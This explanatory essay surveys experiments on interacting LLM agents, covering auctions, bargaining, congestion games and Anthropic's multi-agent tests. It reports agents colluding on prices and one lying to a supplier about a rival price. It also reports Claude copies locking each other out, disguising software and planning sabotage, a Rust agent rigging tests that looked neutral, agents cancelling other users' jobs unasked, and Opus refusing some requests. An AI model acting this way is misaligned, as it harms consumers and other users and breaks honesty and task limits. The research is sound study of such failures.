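The Arena rounds don't show how much the emails helped keep prices high, since sellers can also do that without messages. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets or exceeds an asking price. The study used five sellers and five buyers, all language models. Each seller valued a lot at \$80, and each buyer valued it at \$100. The lots were metal, and each agent could trade one per round for 30 rounds, at the average of the matched bid and asking price.

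With five buyers and five sellers, every lot could trade at any price between \$80 and \$100. The researchers treat \$90 as the competitive price, but it is better understood as an even split of the gain.

In the main experiments the sellers ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model. Some could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The prompt didn't suggest using messages to collude.

| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
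|---|---|---|
| No messages | \$87.71 | \$613 |
| Messages | \$90.52 | \$451 |
| Messages, with an overseer | \$86.24 | \$365 |
| Messages, with pressure for profit | \$96.26 | \$378 |
| Messages, with both | \$96.16 | \$450 |

Sellers who could send messages made more attempts to coordinate, judging by a second model's scores of their written reasoning. Their asking prices stayed above \$90 and grew more alike. Without messages, asking prices were no longer above \$90 after the first ten rounds. The profit estimates are too uncertain to show whether sellers earned more with messages, and higher asking prices can also mean fewer sales. Dividing total profit by average profit per lot suggests roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150.

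Outside pressure had a clearer effect on prices. In one version, the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers that didn't keep healthy profit margins. The average price rose by almost \$6, but total profit didn't rise. The agents weren't necessarily making a mistake, because the chief executive also told them that management scored them on the average price of their completed trades, which can be high even when an agent sells very little.

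In the version with oversight, another model read the sellers' messages for signs of collusion. The prompt warned that colluding sellers would lose their licences, and any seller the overseer caught could send only five characters at a time from then on. Oversight lowered the average price by about \$4. When the sellers faced both the overseer and the chief executive's threat, the price was almost as high as with the threat alone. A firm that pushes its agents hard for profit could undo most of the effect of a regulator's warning.

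GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, which more readily lowered their asking prices to make a sale. The average price was \$91.44 with GPT-4.1 and \$88.63 with Claude. A group of three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers averaged \$89.37 and had the highest total profit, \$638, although the differences in profit could be due to chance.

### A shared gain and a contest over its division

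The sellers' problem with missed sales arises in any bargain. Suppose a bike's owner would part with it for \$30 and a buyer would pay up to \$80. At a price $p$, the seller gains $p - 30$ and the buyer gains $80 - p$. The total is \$50 at every price between those limits, and zero if they don't agree. Kalai and Kalai's formula splits the two gains into

$$(p - 30,\; 80 - p) = (25,\, 25) + (p - 55,\; 55 - p).$$

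The first part is the gain the two sides share if they trade. The second is zero-sum, because every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. Each side wants to move the price in its favor, but pushing too far can end the deal and lose both of them the \$25.

Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model, from 1982, shows how patience affects the division. Two players take turns proposing a split, and each delay makes the gain worth less to them. If A proposes first, A's share is

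$$\frac{1-\delta_B}{1-\delta_A\delta_B},$$

where $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are their discount factors. If both are 0.9, A gets 53%. If B's falls to 0.8, A gets 71%, because B has more to lose from waiting. In this model the players agree immediately, since each can calculate what the other will accept.

Real bargainers seldom know each other's limits, and they can easily lie about their own. A seller wants the buyer to believe that \$60 is the lowest acceptable price, whether or not this is true. Bargainers can also lie about rival offers. In one of Andon Labs' solo runs, Opus 5.5 was paying \$1.35 for each soda but told a new supplier that it was paying \$1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the false price. A more sceptical supplier would have asked for an invoice, which is harder to fake than a claim in an email.

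### Bargaining through unequal agents

Differences in bargaining skill are easiest to measure when agents of different strength trade the same goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes such a market, which the company ran in December 2025 with 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each person then got an agent with a \$100 budget. The agents posted offers and negotiated in the company's Slack workspace without consulting anyone.

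The agents made 186 deals worth just over \$4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In the real market and one of the others, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the remaining two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

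| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Price when selling the same item | \$2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | \$2.45 lower |
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 7 percentage points higher, but not statistically significant |

By these estimates, the same item would sell for \$5.13 more with an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer than with a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer, a difference of about a quarter of the average price of \$20.05. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for \$65 when Opus represented the seller and \$38 when Haiku did. With the limits assumed above, the total gain would be \$50 either way, and the stronger agent would only have moved \$27 of it from the buyer to the seller.

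Anthropic assigned the models at random, which makes the comparison stronger than one between people who had chosen their own agents. But the agents decided which deals to make, so if Opus was better at finding promising partners, the price estimates may overstate its skill at negotiating. The study also doesn't show whether Opus predicted its partners more accurately, so it isn't direct evidence of one-sided modelling.

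The people with weaker agents showed little sign of noticing. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That difference could be due to chance, but the group was too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus. The survey showed people their results from all four markets but not which model had produced them, and sets of different items are hard to compare by price.

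When colleagues traded spare belongings through AI agents, telling an agent to bargain harder didn't reliably help. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about \$6 more per item, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less. Some of the colleagues wanted their agents to be generous, so instructions might matter more between firms with larger sums at stake.

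## Shared resources and conflicting instructions

Agents can interfere with one another without trading or negotiating. Two firms' agents may send vans down the same road, or two researchers' agents may submit jobs to the same server. The value of a choice then depends on how many other agents make it, and the agents that one agent tries to predict may be copies of itself.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

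Suppose 50 commuters choose between two identical roads every morning. If $n$ of them take the same road, each of their trips lasts

$$20 + 80\,\frac{n}{50}$$

minutes. With 25 on each road, every trip takes 60 minutes. Nobody gains by switching, because a road with 26 drivers takes 61.6 minutes. If all 50 choose the same road, they each spend 100 minutes on it. Game theorists call this a congestion game, since each option gets worse as more players choose it.

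Congestion games are potential games, so commuters who reconsidered one at a time would settle into an even split. They can fail to settle when they all reconsider at once. Suppose 30 took road A yesterday and 20 took road B. A commuter who expects the same today will choose B, but if all 50 do so, B jams and A is empty. A commuter who thinks one step further expects everyone to choose B and so takes A, but if all 50 do that, A jams instead. Each extra step of reasoning reverses the choice, and if everyone takes the same number of steps, they all end up on the road they expected to be clear. They would do much better by each tossing a coin, which gives an average trip of 60.8 minutes.

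An early version of this puzzle is the El Farol bar problem of 1994, in which people decide separately whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. It led to the minority game, in which an odd number of players each pick one of two sides and the smaller side wins. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), research on these games found that how well a group shares a resource depends more on its members behaving differently from one another than on how sophisticated each member is.

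### A warning that fills the road

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) put 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on these two roads for 60 rounds. Each agent had the rules and a record of its own last five trips, and was prompted to consider how others might react. The researchers varied the daily message to all the agents and ran each version ten times.

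| Daily message | Agents choosing yesterday's less crowded road | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times | 69% | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 54% | 64 minutes |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 4% | 95 minutes |

Without a message, nearly all the agents changed roads every morning, so the traffic jam moved to the other road. When a warning predicted this switch, they stayed on the crowded road, apparently because they expected the others to leave it. At a split of 47 to 3, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, and any one driver could cut this to 26.4 by switching alone. The agents were far from a Nash equilibrium, yet none of the ten groups had left the jam by round 100.

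Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20, where unwarned agents saw yesterday's travel times, the average trip was 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all 20 warned. About 70% of unwarned agents choose the emptier road, compared with about 4% of warned agents, so a group with roughly 30% of its members warned splits almost evenly between the roads.

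The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning also lengthened trips for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only by 3 to 5 minutes. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before choosing, its trips under the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck on one road in all ten of its runs, including the five with no warning. Luna seems to have reasoned as if it had been warned even when it hadn't. In a sample of its stated reasons from a run with only the tip, 88% mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini.

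People did much better, with twelve groups of 20 averaging 62 minutes, whether they saw the travel times or the tip and warning. Some usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, so the two tendencies roughly cancelled out. Of 100 GPT agents in groups of the same size, 98 followed the tip less than 10% of the time when they saw the warning.

The researchers then mixed people and agents in 24 groups, all of which received the tip and warning.

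| Agents in a group of 20 | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |

The agents kept avoiding the emptier road, and people learned to take it. In the groups with 15 agents, people chose it 95% of the time in the last ten rounds. They did so without accurately judging how many players were agents, since their estimates of the agents' share averaged between 63% and 69% whether it was actually 25%, 50% or 75%. Average travel times in these mixed groups were all shorter than the 96 minutes in an all-agent group of the same size. But with 15 agents, somebody who had sent an agent would have spent almost twice as long on the road as somebody who had chosen in person.

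### Capacity that nobody uses

In the road experiment, a prediction about other drivers pushed the agents together. Plain, correct facts can do the same. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated two servers. Server A had failed and recovered, but the status report still listed it as unavailable. Nine agents each had one job left and one last chance to submit it. All nine saw a record showing that a request to A had just succeeded. A could process six jobs and B could process two, so if $m$ agents chose A and $b$ chose B, the number of finished jobs was

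$$\min(m, 6) + \min(b, 2).$$

Suppose nine agents each send one job to either resource A, which can finish six, or resource B, which can finish two. Sending seven jobs to A and two to B would finish eight. If every agent chooses A, only six jobs finish and B goes unused. An agent that knew the other eight were choosing A would have a 6 in 9 chance of success at A but would be certain to succeed at B. Agents that choose independently with the same probabilities can't reliably finish eight jobs, but they can average 7.40 if each chooses A about 74% of the time.

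None of the five models tested reached that figure. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A and finished about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent most of its requests to B, the smaller server, and finished 4.88. Telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents were competing didn't reduce the crowding overall.

Giving each agent its own random number, with no instructions for using it, raised Sol's average to 7.38 jobs and Gemini's to 7.42. Luna and Haiku still chose A almost every time, and Opus refused to answer a third of the requests. In a follow-up test, Sol finished 7.25 jobs when the nine numbers differed but only 5.12 when all nine agents got the same number, which is worse than with no number at all. Sol tended to choose B when given a high number, so agents that shared a high number crowded the smaller server.

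Ezaki and colleagues also studied how a group discovers that server A has recovered. When no agent had yet succeeded there and the prompt didn't explain that A might recover, Luna and Haiku never tried it in 1,152 decisions. If one agent's attempt informs everybody, each agent has a reason to let another go first. With the explanation and a more detailed status report, 99% of Haiku agents tried A, so the group went from exploring too little to crowding it. The crowding was harmless when only six jobs remained, because A could process them all.

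### What a better model is worth

A firm might hope to avoid the crowd by buying a better model, but its rivals can buy it too. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, worked out when this advantage disappears in the minority game. Suppose ordinary agents lean towards one side, choosing it with probability $\tfrac12 + \epsilon$, and a stronger model detects this and picks the other side with probability $q$. In a large group, the stronger agents win on average until their share of the players reaches

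$$f^* = \frac{2\epsilon}{2\epsilon + 2q - 1}.$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $q$ is 0.8, the threshold is 25%. Above it, the agents trying to avoid the crowd form a crowd themselves. The threshold is lower when the model is more reliable, meaning $q$ is higher.

A small pilot, with one to three runs per group, tested this with 11 agents, some running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A winner scored +1 and a loser −1. A single Pro agent scored 0.11 more per round than the Flash-Lite agents, two or three had no advantage, and six scored 0.33 less. The single agent's lead could be due to chance. The loss with six Pro agents is clearer, but it doesn't show that Pro could predict the other agents' choices, because six agents that choose the same side always form a majority of the 11 and lose.

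### How similarity leads to both collusion and collapse

In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Claude agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded the system with programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. Checking more often may help one agent get ahead of the others, but when all of them do it, almost no requests are accepted. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

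The same report includes two games in which the agents' similarity had opposite effects on how they treated each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. In a pricing game, three to eight sellers with the same wholesale cost each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

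Anthropic calls both pricing results collusion. Agreeing on minimum prices plainly is collusion, but matching prices are weaker evidence of it, because sellers with identical costs and goods would also match each other under full competition, at a price close to cost. The report gives no price levels for these runs. Tacit collusion is still plausible, because language-model sellers in other experiments often kept prices high without messaging each other.

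Agents that always choose alike, such as the kettle shops with identical software, can't exploit one another, but they can all cooperate or all defect. If a price floor appeals to one seller, it will probably appeal to the rest, and the same is true of defecting at a given moment. For the drivers choosing between two roads, similarity can only hurt, because every outcome in which they all choose alike is bad.

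Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured this on simpler tasks. They asked people and 16 language models to name something, such as a city or a letter of the alphabet, and rewarded them either for matching a partner's answer or for differing from it.

| Reward for | Two people agreed | Two copies of a model agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 31% | 72% |
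| Differing | 4% | 27% |

In the second task, the models often wrote, correctly, that they should pick something obscure, but two copies still gave the same answer more than a quarter of the time. Pairing different models reduced agreement in both tasks, which helped when they had to differ and hurt when they had to match. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed what it wrote about the partner but had little effect on the results.

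Some models can coordinate with copies of themselves even when they must choose different actions. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing copies of themselves in one-off games without messages. Several small open models did better than the Nash equilibrium when the game rewarded choosing the same action, but came close to the worst possible result when they had to choose different ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well in both kinds of game. The open models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and the larger ones were not consistently better.

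### Three copies with three instructions

Copies of a model can also come into conflict because their users want different things. Anthropic assigned three copies of the same Claude model to port one Python program, each to a different programming language. Each copy started with no information about the others. They worked on the same machine for up to four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes for each model tested.

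Under the instructions alone, only one agent could succeed. But the users presumably also wanted a working program, and nobody had one while the agents kept undoing each other's changes, so a truce was valuable to all three.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped each other's programs, locked each other out of the machine and disguised their own software. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. In a settlement by force, one agent shut the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one gave up. In a truce, all three agreed on a way to stop, often after apologising, removing their harmful code and asking for a person to decide. The remaining episodes never settled.

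Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models tested, either ended by force or did not end. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5's episodes ended in a truce. That figure counts only final results, and in some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force and later reversed its actions.

Anthropic suspects that a truce depends partly on whether a model considers what the others want and how they will react. The successful episodes fit this, because the agents in them came to see the others as following conflicting orders, not as attackers. But the experiment didn't compare agents prompted to think about the others' goals with agents that weren't, so it can't show that such thinking caused the truces. Predicting another agent's behaviour is not enough for a truce. One Opus 4.6 agent predicted its rival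 well but used the prediction for sabotage, planning to make its own program look like the rival's so that the rival's software would leave it running.

The researchers also argue that capability alone doesn't make agents cooperate, since the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace and could take forceful action faster. The final outcomes support this less clearly, because newer models settled more often than the oldest ones. The models also differ in training, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of capability. It shows that a strong model can do considerable damage before it reaches a truce.

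A truce between agents may also fail some of their users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which language ran the program fastest and let the agent using that language take over. The agent assigned to Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When it won, the others gave up the tasks their users had set them. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes the difficulty this creates for training. Developers want agents to stay on task when a group tries to draw them into misconduct, but an agent that is too determined may escalate a conflict it should have stopped to report.

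### Working together on a common goal

Anthropic's agents also struggled to share work when they all had the same goal. The researchers told groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game together over 12 hours, and all the games were bad. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the code, but these often clashed and the agents abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

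Agents also had difficulty pooling information. In another test, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favored the wrong one, but each agent also held facts of its own that together favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, while groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. Making agents trust each other more isn't a simple remedy. In a separate test, where one of four sources told lies, accuracy fell as the lies became more frequent, most of all for the Sonnet models.

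Groups did better when their members' tasks didn't depend on each other. Forty-five Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 software vulnerabilities, while agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21. But the group used about four times as much computation and could search more widely. In the code that both searched, the two methods cost about the same per vulnerability.

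### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

In ordinary use, agents that share a resource will often have different users whose wishes only partly conflict. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested whether such users do better with one agent each or with a single coordinator acting for all of them. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and used up to five models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max. In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers share a budget for computing jobs. In the second, programmers compete to get their fixes into a software release. In the third, urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives the Claude models' results as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

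| Setting | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team with messages | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, a group orders food or books a trip together, and one user has a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

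Being able to send messages mattered a great deal in some settings. In the computing-budget setting, teams that couldn't communicate scored only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 teams did better without messages, scoring 81% compared with 70% in the episodes that both kinds of team ran. The teams without messages could still read shared notes about the patients.

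The teams failed in different ways. As the number of researchers rose from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without asking between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually had higher total scores than other episodes of the same scenario, so a high total can hide that some agents sacrificed other users' work.

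The main problem in the group bookings was unread messages. The special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. When the researchers reran failed episodes and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% without the block.

These results don't show that separate agents must do worse than a coordinator. The coordinator's lead comes partly from seeing every request and partly from having no single user to favour. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on information from other callers raised the Opus 5 teams to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. With the computing budget, Claude teams of every size did better with an added agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own.

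Whether a coordinator is desirable also depends on whom it serves. An agent that divides a computing budget among 16 researchers can help them get more of their important work done, but an agent that sets the prices for both kettle shops is a monopolist.
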